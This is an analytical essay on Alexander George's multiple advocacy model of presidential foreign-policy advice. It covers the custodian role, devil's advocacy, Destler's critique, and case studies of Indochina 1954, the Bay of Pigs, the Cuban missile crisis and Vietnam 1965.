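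The condition about resources is the most distinctive. In *Presidential Decision Making*, Pfiffner (2005) explains George's reasoning that a president may have advisers with quite different views and still hear only one case made properly. If the Defense Department sends a cabinet secretary backed by 50 analysts and the other side sends a junior diplomat with a memo, the president learns mainly which side is better staffed. George applied the same reasoning to task forces, where one member from each agency isn't enough if some of them lack the standing or skill to argue.

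Advocates also know which kind of meeting suits them. Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, praised Truman for running NSC meetings like a law court. That format favored Acheson because Truman relied heavily on his expertise. Acheson disliked the informal group that Kennedy assembled during the Cuban missile crisis, where he had less influence.

An experiment by Joseph Bower provides some evidence on whether disagreement helps. He simulated 58 budget committees of three Harvard business students each. Members shared the same goals in some committees and had different goals in others. Conflict could help a group solve its problem, but severe conflict made agreement less likely. Bower's committees decided by majority or unanimous vote, whereas a president can listen to the argument and then decide alone. George suggested that a leader with this power might get the benefit of conflict without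 the deadlock, but Bower hadn't tested groups with such a leader.

### The nine malfunctions

George defined a malfunction as a failure to carry out some part of rational decision-making, such as looking for options or testing assumptions. He distinguished malfunctions from bad outcomes, since later events can make a well-made decision turn out badly.

| What goes wrong | George's case |
|---|---|
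| The president and his advisers agree too readily on what the problem is and how to respond | Dominican Republic, 1965 |
| Advisers disagree, but their debate doesn't cover the full range of options | Vietnam, 1964–65 |
| Nobody argues for an unpopular option | Korea, June 1950 |
| Advisers settle their differences privately and give the president a unanimous recommendation | A proposed NATO nuclear fleet, 1964 |
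| Advisers agree among themselves that the president must face a hard decision, but nobody tells him | Korea, November 1950 |
| The president depends on a single channel of information | Bay of Pigs, 1961; Dominican Republic, 1965 |
| Only a plan's supporters have evaluated its key assumptions | Bay of Pigs, 1961 |
| An adviser objects to a plan, and the president doesn't ask a qualified group to examine the objection | Vietnam, 1961 |
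| The president trusts a consensus without checking how firm it is or how his advisers reached it | Bay of Pigs, 1961 |

Advisers who settle their disagreements privately can badly mislead a president. Suppose five advisers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they split three to two, the two dissenters cancel out two votes of the majority, and the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single adviser. Now suppose the dissenters give way before the meeting. A president who takes the five-to-none vote at face value would put the odds that the advisers are right at 1,024 to 1 (4⁵), even though they know no more than they did when they were split. Policy questions rarely have such clear answers, but a president who hears only the final recommendation can make the same mistake.

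Historians dispute some of George's cases. In November 1950, American forces under General Douglas MacArthur were advancing through North Korea toward China. According to the political scientist Richard Neustadt, Truman's advisers feared a disaster, but none of them pressed Truman to change the general's orders. David McLellan later showed that Acheson was fairly optimistic at two meetings on November 21. George attributed this change of mood to Chinese troops breaking off contact earlier that month, which gradually eased fears in Washington. If so, nobody spoke up in late November partly because the advisers had stopped worrying, and the malfunction fits early November much better.

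The list also rests on few decisions. Three of the nine malfunctions come from the Bay of Pigs, and the rest come from six other episodes. George acknowledged that his evidence covered only a special class of foreign policy decisions. He also looked for malfunctions mainly in decisions that people had reason to criticise. To show that a malfunction makes failure more likely, he would have needed to count how often it occurred before decisions that went well.

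### The custodian and his four forbidden jobs

George gave the job of custodian to the president's special assistant for national security affairs, now called the national security adviser. In Wilt's summary, the president acts as a magistrate who hears the arguments, and the custodian manages the process. The custodian gets help for weak advocates and brings in someone to argue for any option that has no supporter. He also opens new channels of information, has outsiders test a plan's assumptions, and watches for the nine malfunctions.

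George thought the custodian should not also take on any of four other jobs, because each creates a conflict of interest:

- As a policy adviser, he would have a favorite option and a reason to give its rivals less help.
- As a public spokesman, he would find it awkward to reopen a policy he had just defended on television.
- As a guardian of the president's personal power, he might bury a sound option because it was politically costly.
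- As the person who carries out decisions, he would be judging his own work whenever someone reported that a policy was failing.

George wanted to remove the custodian's stake in the answer, much as New Jersey's Medicaid program did when it barred second surgeons from operating.

The nearest example in practice was Robert Cutler, who ran Eisenhower's NSC meetings. Johnson, the former NSC staff member, recalled that all but one of the men who held Cutler's post under Eisenhower lacked expertise in foreign affairs or defense. They ran the system and for the most part did not give independent advice.

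McGeorge Bundy, who held the post under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, combined the roles. One highly critical account claims that he favored intervening in the Dominican Republic. If that is right, George wrote, it must have been hard for him to protect the president's options at the same time. The nuclear fleet is a more ambiguous case. In one account, Bundy stepped in to keep Johnson's options open when the fleet's supporters pressed for a decision. In others, he had opposed the fleet all along and was waiting for a chance to act against it. Bundy's move would have looked the same either way, so a president can't easily tell whether his custodian is neutral.

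Few later advisers have kept to George's rule. According to *The Role of the National Security Adviser* (2019), national security advisers have both managed the process and advised on policy ever since the Kennedy administration. Daalder and Destler (2009) treat both roles as part of the job, writing that the adviser must give the president confidential advice while earning a reputation as an honest broker among the departments.

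Combining the roles can apparently work. *The Role of the National Security Advisor and the 2006 Iraq Strategy* (2014) concludes that Stephen Hadley improved the George W. Bush administration's review of the Iraq war as an honest broker while also promoting new policy ideas. But this is a single case, and Moens (1990), in *Foreign Policy Under Carter*, describes Zbigniew Brzezinski changing from broker to advocate. Pfiffner's looser rule lets the broker give his own advice as long as he doesn't use his position to undermine other people's. That seems more realistic than a ban, but it depends on the other advisers being able to check what he tells the president about their views.

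### One question from start to finish

Suppose an allied government is losing ground to rebels and asks the United States for troops. The Defense Department wants to send 20,000. The State Department would rather send money and military trainers, and nobody proposes staying out.

The custodian notices the gap and looks for someone who really believes the United States should stay out. He finds a regional specialist in the State Department whose superiors have ignored her. She has no staff, so he lends her two analysts and gives her access to the same intelligence reports that the other advocates have.

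He then finds that almost everything Washington knows about the rebels comes from one embassy, whose ambassador wants troops sent. He sends a separate observer before the decision is made. In the Dominican crisis, President Johnson sent an extra envoy to report on events only after he had decided to intervene openly.

Defense's plan assumes that the rebels will give up within six months. Its planners have checked this themselves, so the custodian asks a group with no part in the plan to check it again. The group thinks two years is more likely.

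The three advocates now argue in front of the president and answer one another. Before the next meeting, Defense and State agree on a compromise of 8,000 troops. The custodian tells the president that the number is a compromise and that neither department thinks it is right. The president asks each secretary what he would recommend if the other had not been in the room. Then he decides, and somebody other than the custodian oversees the operation.

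The custodian has a lot of influence here, even though he never recommends a policy. He decided that staying out deserved an advocate and that the six-month assumption needed another check. Another custodian might have been equally fair to the options he noticed but overlooked the option of staying out.

### Why not appoint a devil's advocate?

A president could avoid much of this work by telling one adviser to attack whatever the others propose. Irving Janis, the psychologist who coined the term "groupthink" for the way close-knit groups stop thinking critically, suggested such a devil's advocate as one remedy. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October* (Marchio, 2023) describes how American intelligence agencies tried to make the role permanent in the mid-1970s.

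George was skeptical of devil's advocates. They may not believe their own objections, and their colleagues know it. They usually have no department to supply evidence, and they lose nothing if the president ignores them. James Thomson, who had worked in Johnson's administration, described how Vietnam policymakers "domesticated" their dissenters. Once everyone expects a colleague to object, they can listen politely, carry on, and feel they have heard the other side.

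A president may punish real advocates for their dissent. After Vice President Hubert Humphrey opposed the bombing of North Vietnam, the White House reportedly shut him out of its inner meetings for months. An assigned critic can object with less risk to his career. He may also be the president's best option when everyone sincerely agrees and nobody can find a believer in the alternative. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a later reassessment of both methods, finds that devil's advocates help somewhat against conformity but are hard to use well.

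### Interested advocates who hear each other

Multiple advocacy accepts that advisers may be biased and relies on their rivals having both the motive and the means to expose weak arguments. For example, a general may argue for the option that gives the Army a larger role, and a diplomat for the one that keeps negotiations under State Department control. George added that an analytical staff reporting directly to the president can keep the advocates' claims in check.

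Multiple advocacy uses departments' different incentives, but it works only if those incentives conflict. If every department would gain money or prestige from a new commitment abroad, giving them equal resources produces a balanced debate about how to make the commitment. Only an advocate for staying out would have a reason to question the commitment itself.

The advisers are also less independent than blinded pathologists, because they hear one another, often know what the president wants, and may change their positions during the debate. George cited the mathematician John von Neumann's work on building a reliable machine out of unreliable parts, which other scholars had used to defend overlap between agencies. But departments, like doctors, can make the same mistakes. Jeffrey Race, whose work George also cited, argued that American policymakers systematically suppressed certain ways of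 thinking about revolutionary movements.

Experts may also tacitly agree not to question each other's specialties, much like the "collegial taboo" that Israeli doctors described. George therefore saw a use for a generalist, who can ask basic questions the experts have overlooked. He doubted that the president could fill this role himself.

George's model emphasizes information more than independence. It calls for several channels to the president and equal access for the advocates. But sharing information fairly doesn't help much if the government knows too little. George thought the advocacy over Indochina in 1954 was unusually vigorous and effective, yet he conceded that none of the participants had an adequate analytical basis for what they said.

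### Destler's objections

The American Political Science Review (1972) printed George's article, followed by a comment from Destler and a rejoinder from George. In *Comment*, Destler (1972) argued that George had defined the custodian's role carefully but paid very little attention to how anyone would get the power to perform it. He saw the same flaw in earlier plans to reorganise foreign policy, such as Nelson Rockefeller's proposal for a "First Secretary of the Government". Cutler's example didn't reassure him, because Cutler seemed to have had far less influence than a custodian would need.

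George's article strengthens this objection. It lists the assets that give an official weight in policy debates, including access to the president, responsibility for carrying out decisions, and allies in Congress and the press. George's rules deny the custodian responsibility for carrying out decisions, and a custodian who can't be a public spokesman will find it hard to win allies, so he must rely on his access to the president. A cabinet secretary will put up with an official who lends analysts to his opponents only if he believes the president wants it done.

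George could reply that the custodian was never supposed to act alone, because he required the president to take part. This is a fair answer, but he would be conceding that the system can't be imposed on a president who doesn't want it.

Presidents have good reasons not to want multiple advocacy. Destler quotes Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's aide, as saying that a president choosing between conflicting advice is also "choosing between conflicting advisers". Sorensen thought a president would be slow to overrule a cabinet officer who had staked his prestige on a position. Open debate encourages advisers to stake their prestige in this way. A president who hears the same disagreement privately can reject an adviser's plan without embarrassing him.

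Destler also worried about what happens after the decision. He quotes Kissinger as calling the belief that officials consistently follow presidential orders "nonsense" and saying that he spent considerable time making sure they did. If the custodian has no part in enforcing decisions, a department that lost the argument may still get its way by delaying. Destler preferred to put a team of senior State Department officials, led by the secretary of state, in charge of both policy and daily operations. Such a team could follow a decision through, but this arrangement would also put one of the main advocates in charge of the debate.

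George agreed with management researchers that a decision's effectiveness depends on its quality, whether subordinates accept it, and how long it takes to make. A department may cooperate more readily if the president has given its case a full hearing, but it may also resent having lost in front of its rivals. George's cases don't show which reaction is more common.

Debate also takes time, and the president's time is especially scarce. George reasonably agreed that quality should count most in strategic decisions that can't be reversed, so a president could save the full process for those and handle routine matters more quickly. Crises are harder because, as George recognised, they put the most strain on multiple advocacy just when the president most needs a balanced view of his options.

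More advocates also mean more people who can leak. George's list of assets includes the ability to find allies in Congress and the press, which the losing side can use to reopen a decision. But secrecy has risks too. In May 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane two weeks before a summit in Paris. According to Wilt, only nine officials besides President Eisenhower knew about the flights, and two CIA men ran the program with almost no challenge. The officials assumed that no pilot would survive a crash. The government put out a cover story about a weather flight, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then revealed that the pilot was alive. A wider debate might have exposed the program, but someone might also have asked what would happen if a pilot survived.

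### The 1980 book and the president's own style

George developed the model further for a government commission on foreign policy. *Memo for (Sanitized) from Fisher Howe* (Howe, 1974), written by one of the commission's officials, mentions George's proposed study on minimising "irrationality". George published a book, *Presidential Decisionmaking in Foreign Policy*, in 1980.

The book focuses much more on the president's mind. According to *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Renshon and Renshon, 2008), George thought that stress impairs leaders' attention, makes their thinking more rigid, shortens their perspective, and leads them to shift the burden to the opponent. There is good evidence that stress makes thinking more rigid, but no data to confirm the last effect.

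Even the feeling of being short of time can narrow a debate. In a 1993 experiment that Renshon and Renshon describe, two groups had the same time for a task, but the researchers told one group it would have to hurry. That group came up with fewer alternatives and thought less about consequences. A custodian could therefore help by finding out whether a deadline is real.

George also came to think that an advisory system has to suit the president who uses it. Presidents differ in how they take in information, how confident they feel about a subject, and how well they tolerate conflict. Some like to hear their advisers argue, and others would rather read a paper alone. A president who hates confrontation will probably cancel meetings meant for debate, or start consulting a few friends instead. George had mostly asked in 1972 what a good process requires, but by 1980 he was also asking which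 parts of it a particular president would use.

This partly answers Mitchell's objection in *Building Effective Advisory System* that prescribing multiple advocacy means expecting presidents to adapt to a system that may not fit them. Kowert, whose work Pfiffner summarises, similarly argues that "open" presidents such as Eisenhower do best with conflicting advice, while others, such as Reagan, are more comfortable with consensus and a small group of advisers.

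But comfort is a poor guide to what a president needs. A president who dislikes disagreement is probably the most likely to miss a bad assumption, and fitting the advisory system to his style could remove the people who would point it out. Style also doesn't determine how a president uses his advisers. Eisenhower had his debate Indochina in front of him, but he let a handful of officials run the U-2 flights.

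A custodian can change the form of the debate without dropping any of the advocates. If the president won't sit through an argument, each advocate can write a short case for one option and a reply to the others. The president can then read them all before he sees any joint recommendation.

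## Four presidential decisions: Indochina 1954, the Bay of Pigs, the Cuban missile crisis and Vietnam 1965

President Kennedy made two major decisions about Cuba 18 months apart, and he changed how he took advice in between. Eisenhower in 1954 and Lyndon Johnson in 1965 each had to decide whether to fight Communist forces in Vietnam. A change of president therefore cannot explain why the two Cuban decisions had different results, nor can a difference in region explain why the two Vietnam decisions did.

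### The Bay of Pigs: planners who judged their own plan

In April 1961, about 1,500 Cuban exiles armed and trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro had an army of 32,000 and a militia of 200,000, so the plan had little chance unless the landing set off an uprising. His forces defeated the exiles within three days.

The officers preparing the invasion also judged how likely an uprising was. In the CIA's internal investigation, *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation*, Kirkpatrick (1961) describes a four-officer intelligence unit that worked under the Marine colonel in charge of the landing. The unit received reports from across the government and interpreted them for the invasion plans. The project also had a regular intelligence section, but its chief was not welcome at staff meetings, could not enter the war room and had no clearance for aerial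 photographs.

The planners' estimates of resistance inside Cuba rose quickly. On March 11 they counted 1,200 guerrillas and 1,000 other people engaged in conspiracy and sabotage. A paper dated March 16, since released by the National Archives, predicted that a quarter of Cubans would actively support a successful landing. By April 12 the planners were writing of nearly 7,000 "insurgents", a word Kirkpatrick suspected covered anyone who disliked Castro. Meanwhile, intelligence reports showed that Castro's police were arresting agents and breaking up guerrilla groups.

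Robert Amory ran the CIA's analytical side and knew something about amphibious warfare, but nobody officially told him about the Bay of Pigs plan. In *Robert Amory, Jr. Oral History Interview* (1966), he recalls being the duty officer on the day before the landing. He had asked Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, what to do if anything came up, and Dulles told him it was none of his business. Amory opened the routine cables, went home and played five sets of tennis.

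The secrecy was much more effective at excluding the CIA's own analysts than at keeping information from Castro. American newspapers had been reporting on the exiles' training for more than three months. According to the National Security Archive (2026), a research group that publishes declassified records, Cuban agents had described the training base in Guatemala in detail four months before the invasion.

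### The objections Kennedy heard in 1961

In early February, according to a chronology that the A-Mark Foundation reproduces, Kennedy twice asked McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, whether the departments still differed over Cuba, and said he wanted to hear about it if they did. Bundy told him that Defense and the CIA were enthusiastic and that the State Department was much cooler. Later that month, Kennedy asked for an examination of all the alternatives.

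Several people had doubts. At a January meeting, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara questioned whether so small a force could achieve anything worthwhile, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Schlesinger warned in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy* that the world would blame the United States however well it disguised the invasion. Bowles (1961) called the proposal "profoundly disturbing" in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Bowles)*. On April 4, Senator William Fulbright objected in front of Kennedy. He was the only outsider in the room, according to Time's *How the Cuban Invasion Failed*.

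Most of these objections concerned morality and diplomacy. The critics had no independent evidence about Cuban resistance, so they were poorly placed to challenge the claim that mattered most. Some also had trouble being heard. Bowles had addressed his memo to his superior, Secretary of State Dean Rusk, and Amory says that Rusk suppressed him. Kennedy moved Bowles out of his post that November, though Bowles had enemies besides the supporters of the invasion. Schlesinger put his case to Kennedy in writing but, by Amory's account, kept quiet in discussion until the end.

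The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had preferred an earlier proposed landing site near the town of Trinidad, but senior civilians apparently never learned this. The chiefs reviewed later changes to the plan piecemeal and received the final version only orally. The Cuba Study Group, which investigated for Kennedy, concluded that by going along with the new site the chiefs gave others the impression that they approved of it. The chiefs later said they had regarded the operation as the CIA's. Kennedy could easily have taken their silence as a second opinion confirming the military plan.

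He also believed that the exiles could fight on as guerrillas if the landing failed. But the new site was a swamp, far from the mountains near Trinidad. The CIA acknowledged in its *Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* (1961) that the brigade had never trained as a guerrilla force, although about 375 of its early members had received guerrilla training before it was organised.

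The planners had strong reasons to go ahead. Richard Bissell, who directed the project, had spent more than a year on it, and Bowles warned that able people had become "emotionally involved in its success". Cancelling would have left 1,500 angry exiles free to tell everyone what had happened. Amory's analysts had estimated that Castro was growing stronger, and Bissell used this estimate to tell Kennedy that it was now or never. Almost none of the analysts had a chance to say whether the plan would work.

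### Would better advice have stopped the invasion?

On the night before the landing, Kennedy cancelled an air strike meant to destroy the rest of Castro's planes. The project's two operational chiefs had warned Bissell that cancelling it would be disastrous. Rusk offered Bissell and Dulles's deputy a chance to telephone the president, but they declined. Rusk concluded that the strike wasn't vital, and Kennedy never heard from the people who knew most about the landing.

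The Marine colonel Jack Hawkins thought the cancellation had doomed the operation. The Cuba Study Group's *Immediate Causes of Failure of the Operation Zapata* (1961) attributes the defeat to a shortage of ammunition, caused largely by Castro's planes sinking or driving off the supply ships. The group denied that poor intelligence had contributed much to it. It also doubted that the exiles could have held out for long without a popular uprising or open American help, even with control of the air.

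Dulles and Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, sat on the study group and dissented from that last point. They thought that air cover and enough ammunition might have started a chain reaction across Cuba. But both men were judging an operation that their own organisations had planned or reviewed, the same problem that had affected the invasion plan.

Kirkpatrick's report has its own bias. According to a CIA history, his instructions were to judge only the agency's performance, so he was bound to find most of the fault there. Bissell answered him at length in *An Analysis of the Cuban Operation*. The CIA historian Jack Pfeiffer later called Kirkpatrick's report biased and blamed Kennedy, but FAS, a science-policy group, notes that the agency's chief historians considered Pfeiffer's draft too polemical to publish.

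Kirkpatrick still has the stronger argument about the quality of the advice. Intelligence studies written outside the project already contained clear warnings, so a reviewer would not have needed hindsight. Even a successful air strike would have left 1,500 men facing an army more than 20 times as large.

It is harder to say whether Kennedy would have listened. Amory agreed with his interviewer that Kennedy was "a little bit trapped", because Eisenhower had begun the project and Republicans would have accused Kennedy of abandoning Cuba. Afterwards, the new CIA director, John McCone, called in Amory's analysts to comment on every large operation. They could ask how many agents the CIA really had in a country and whether those people could overthrow its government.

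### The missile crisis: rival plans

In October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy formed a group of advisers, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm). He included Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev well, and brought in former officials such as Dean Acheson.

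At the first meeting of the Cuban missile crisis, specialists in aerial photography showed Kennedy the pictures, and he asked how they could tell what kind of missiles these were. He therefore had the raw information and people who could explain it and had no stake in a particular response. In 1961, Bissell gave the main presentation at a meeting 11 days before the Bay of Pigs landing, according to the State Department.

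Kennedy kept to his campaign schedule for part of the first week, partly to avoid alarming the public, and the ExComm met without him. His brother Robert, the attorney general, thought people spoke more freely when the president was away. On October 19, members split into groups to write the cases for a naval blockade and an air strike, then exchanged papers and criticised each other's plans. This was close to the multiple advocacy that Alexander George later proposed, though Robert Kennedy, as the president's brother, was hardly a neutral manager.

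The debate seems to have affected the decision. On the first day, Kennedy said he would certainly destroy the missiles from the air. By the weekend, he had chosen a blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to back down. Kennedy might have changed his mind anyway, but the blockade plan was ready when he chose it because others had spent days working it out.

The advisers' interests differed too. The Joint Chiefs would have run an air strike and an invasion, and they favored both. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told Kennedy directly that a blockade was almost as bad as appeasing Hitler at Munich, and he kept his job. Arguing for concessions was riskier. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, suggested giving up American bases in return for the removal of the missiles. Weeks later, a magazine article co-written by one of Kennedy's friends quoted an unnamed official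 saying that Stevenson "wanted a Munich".

### What the White House tapes changed

Kennedy secretly recorded many of the ExComm meetings. Sheldon Stern, a historian at the Kennedy Library, was the first person outside the group to hear the recordings. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, he recalls assuming that the usual accounts were basically accurate, especially Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*, published posthumously in 1969.

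The memoir portrays Robert Kennedy as arguing for restraint. Stern, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory*, found that he was consistently a hardliner who opposed the blockade and wanted air strikes. The president himself often resisted both his civilian advisers and the Joint Chiefs. The older account is still repeated. In History News Network's *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis*, Stern objects that Caro, Johnson's biographer, gets the ExComm's discussions wrong, including Robert Kennedy's part in them.

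The difference is clearest on October 27, when Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. On the tape, Kennedy says that most people would consider this a fair trade. Most of his advisers argue against it, largely because the trade would look like selling out an ally. Thompson tells Kennedy directly that he disagrees and thinks Khrushchev may settle for less.

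That evening, Kennedy took a smaller group into the Oval Office. They agreed that Robert Kennedy would tell the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within a few months, as long as Moscow kept this secret. They did not tell the rest of the ExComm, including Vice President Johnson and McCone. The next day, Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw his missiles.

The Oval Office meeting has no known recording, so the evidence comes from people who were there and spoke about it years later. *Thirteen Days* conceals the deal. Theodore Sorensen, who edited the book, admitted in 1989 that he had removed an explicit reference to it from Robert Kennedy's diary.

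The crisis is therefore an awkward model of group decision-making. Open debate helped Kennedy move from an air strike to a blockade. But to end the crisis, he offered a trade that most of his advisers had opposed, and he hid it from several of them. If he had followed the majority on October 27, he would have given Khrushchev less reason to agree.

All the advisers also had the same gaps in their knowledge. American intelligence greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba, which was about 42,000, and did not know that they had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. More debate among them could not have revealed this. Luck also helped. On October 27, Soviet officers shot down a U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's approval, and the crisis might have ended very differently if Kennedy had retaliated.

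The ExComm also did not have to ask why Khrushchev had sent the missiles. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, endorses Stern's conclusion that Kennedy's administration bore "a substantial share of the responsibility" for the crisis. The Bay of Pigs invasion had given Castro good reason to want Soviet protection, so even if Kennedy handled the crisis well, he had helped to cause it.

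### Indochina, 1954: Eisenhower hears both sides

*How Presidents Test Reality*, by Burke and Greenstein, is the best-known comparison of the advice presidents received on Vietnam. Burke and Greenstein chose Eisenhower and Johnson partly because the two differed about as much as any two modern presidents in their leadership styles and advisory systems. Both presidents heard advisers argue intensely for and against intervention, so the presence of disagreement can't explain why Johnson went to war and Eisenhower didn't.

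In March 1954, Communist-led Vietnamese forces surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, and France asked for American air strikes. Eisenhower discussed Indochina at regular meetings of the National Security Council. Officials received papers beforehand, and Robert Cutler managed the agenda. At the meetings, Eisenhower argued with his advisers and let them argue with one another. He also consulted smaller groups in private.

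Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted to bomb the besiegers. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the Army, replied that bombing would not win the war. The Army estimated that victory would take seven American divisions if the French left, and more if China joined in.

Each man's position suited his service. Radford came from naval aviation, and carrier planes could have taken part in the strike. Ridgway's soldiers would have had to fight on the ground if the strike failed, at a time when Eisenhower was shrinking the Army. Their interests conflicted, and each had a professional staff to help him test the other's case. Treasury Secretary George Humphrey worried about the cost.

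Much of the raw information came from the French, who wanted American help. But the Army could estimate for itself what a ground war would require, so Eisenhower did not have to take that estimate from the people asking for troops.

Advisers could disagree with Eisenhower fairly safely. In late April, Harold Stassen, who ran foreign aid, urged him to send troops even if Britain refused to join. Eisenhower explained why he disagreed, and Stassen stayed in the government. Ridgway left in 1955 after a single term, but he had quarrelled with Eisenhower mainly over the Army's budget.

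### Did the debate keep Eisenhower out?

Eisenhower may not have needed much persuading. In January, before the siege began, he told the council that he could hardly imagine putting American ground troops in Southeast Asia. He had also run a far larger war than any of his advisers had and could judge a military plan himself.

Congress and Britain limited his choices further. On April 3, congressional leaders told Radford and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, Allen's brother, that they would support intervention only if allies took part. One of those leaders was Lyndon Johnson, then the senior Democrat in the Senate. Britain refused to join, and Dien Bien Phu fell on May 7.

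Burke and Greenstein treat unilateral and multilateral intervention as separate questions, which is helpful because Eisenhower was unwilling to go in alone but let Dulles look for allies for weeks. If Britain had agreed to join, the same advisory system might have led to war. Eisenhower went on to support a new government in South Vietnam, which left his successors with a commitment that he had not faced in 1954.

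### Vietnam, 1965: when did Johnson decide?

By January 1965, South Vietnam was losing to the Communist-led Viet Cong guerrillas. Bundy and McNamara told Johnson that he had to choose between using more force and negotiating. In a memo quoted in The 60s at 50 (2015), they favored force but wanted both options "argued out before you".

Johnson then went to war in stages, which *How Presidents Test Reality* traces from entering the war through gradual escalation to an open-ended commitment. He began regular bombing of North Vietnam and sent Marines in March. By mid-May there were 47,000 American troops in South Vietnam, and each step had made withdrawal harder to choose. In late July, after several days of meetings, Johnson approved 50,000 more and privately agreed to another 50,000 before the end of the year. As *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam* argues, historians have made too much of the July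 meetings, because the war was already under way.

Most of the information about the war came from McNamara's department and General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, who was asking for the troops. McNamara, Rusk and Bundy had all recommended earlier steps, so withdrawal would have meant admitting that their advice had failed. In 1954, the Army had worked out what a war it didn't want would require, but in 1965 no department with comparable resources argued for leaving.

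McNamara (1965), in *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, listed three options: withdraw, hold on with about 75,000 troops while the American position probably weakened, or expand the war substantially. He recommended expansion. His descriptions may have been honest, but they made withdrawal look like an immediate defeat and holding on look like a slow one.

### How Johnson heard George Ball

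George Ball, who had replaced Bowles as under secretary of state, made the main argument for withdrawal. In October 1964, he wrote a long memo questioning the assumptions behind the war and gave it to Rusk, McNamara and Bundy. Johnson received it, through an aide, only in late February 1965, after he had approved regular bombing.

From that point Ball had access to the president. In *George Ball -- Interview II* (1971), Ball traces one of his settlement plans to an April 21 meeting with Johnson about a proposed escalation. On July 1, in *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam* (1965), he urged Johnson to negotiate a way out. He wrote that "no one can assure you that we can beat the Viet Cong", however many troops the United States sent.

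Bundy sent Johnson this memo along with papers from Rusk, McNamara and his brother William, a State Department official. In his covering note, he guessed that Johnson would want to "listen hard to George Ball and then reject his proposal", after which discussion could move on to the narrower choice between the other plans. A custodian in Alexander George's sense should have made sure that the weakest advocate had a fair chance, but Bundy suggested how the president could set Ball's proposal aside.

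On July 21, Johnson asked whether anyone opposed McNamara's plan, and Ball said he did. Johnson gave him time that afternoon to make his case. Ball predicted a long war with a messy end and showed how support for the Korean War had fallen as casualties rose. Rusk, McNamara, Bundy and Henry Cabot Lodge, the incoming ambassador to South Vietnam, all argued against him.

Johnson had probably made up his mind already. Four days earlier, McNamara's deputy had cabled McNamara in Saigon that the president currently intended to approve the troops. Johnson could still have changed course, and he questioned the generals closely that week. But Ball had one afternoon to change the president's mind, and nobody of equal rank supported him.

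More facts might not have settled the argument, because the advisers valued different things. John McNaughton, one of McNamara's assistants, assigned 70% of the American purpose in Vietnam to avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20% to keeping territory from China and 10% to helping the South Vietnamese live more freely. His figures appear in the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history reproduced in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*. Ball was willing to accept a certain but limited humiliation to avoid risking a worse defeat later, which to someone with McNaughton's priorities meant giving up the main goal at the start.

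### Was Ball a real dissenter?

James Thomson called Ball the administration's devil's advocate and counted him among its domesticated dissenters. Bundy's note fits this description almost perfectly.

Ball rejected the label. He wrote in his memoirs that Johnson had proposed it as a cover story, so that outsiders who heard about Ball's views would not conclude that the government was divided. The record supports his sincerity, since someone playing a part would be unlikely to keep arguing for as long as he did. He continued to argue for withdrawal or restraint after losing in July 1965, and in January 1966 he warned in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson* that resuming the bombing of the North could bring war with China.

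Thomson can still be right about the effect, because Ball's colleagues could treat his objections as a routine to sit through even though he meant them. A president who wants real advocates therefore has to do more than find people who believe their own arguments.

Ball suffered little for his dissent. In *George Ball -- Interview I* (1971), he says he found Johnson relatively easy to work with as president. He also kept his place in the inner meetings, unlike Vice President Humphrey. Ball was discreet and defended the administration's policy in public, so Johnson could hear him privately without much political risk. This protected Ball's position but also let Johnson ignore him with little consequence.

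Domestic politics may also explain Johnson's choice. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices* reports that he believed Congress would have killed the Great Society, his program of social reform, if he had backed away from Vietnam in 1965. If this was why he escalated, he understood Ball's case and rejected it for reasons that had little to do with winning the war.

The missile crisis, the Kennedy administration's most admired success, may also have misled Johnson, who apparently never learned about the trade that ended it. Bundy later wrote that the secrecy had led colleagues and successors to think that standing firm had been enough. Nobody can know how much this influenced Johnson's decisions on Vietnam in 1965.

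### How much four cases can prove

These four decisions are weak evidence that good process leads to good results, even if the missile crisis and Dien Bien Phu count as good processes with good results and the other two as bad processes with bad results. There are six ways to pick two decisions out of four, so if process had no effect on results, two good processes would still line up with two good results one time in six by chance. The evidence is weaker still because historians picked these decisions for their contrasts and knew how each one had turned out.

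Other differences could also explain the results.

| Decision | The president's early leaning | Pressure from outside his circle of advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Indochina, 1954 | Against ground troops | Congress insisted on allies, and Britain refused |
| Bay of Pigs, 1961 | Toward a quieter operation | He had inherited the plan, and the exiles were waiting |
| Missile crisis, 1962 | Toward an air strike | Nuclear war was possible, and elections were three weeks away |
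| Vietnam, 1965 | Against losing South Vietnam | He feared for his reforms, and American troops were already there |

Kennedy had been president for less than three months at the time of the Bay of Pigs invasion and for 21 months when he learned of the missiles. By then he was warier of military and intelligence advice, which could have improved his decisions even if he had run his meetings the same way. Comparing Indochina in 1954 with Vietnam in 1965 has a similar problem, because Eisenhower could refuse to rescue France, whereas Johnson would have had to abandon a government that the United States had supported for a decade.

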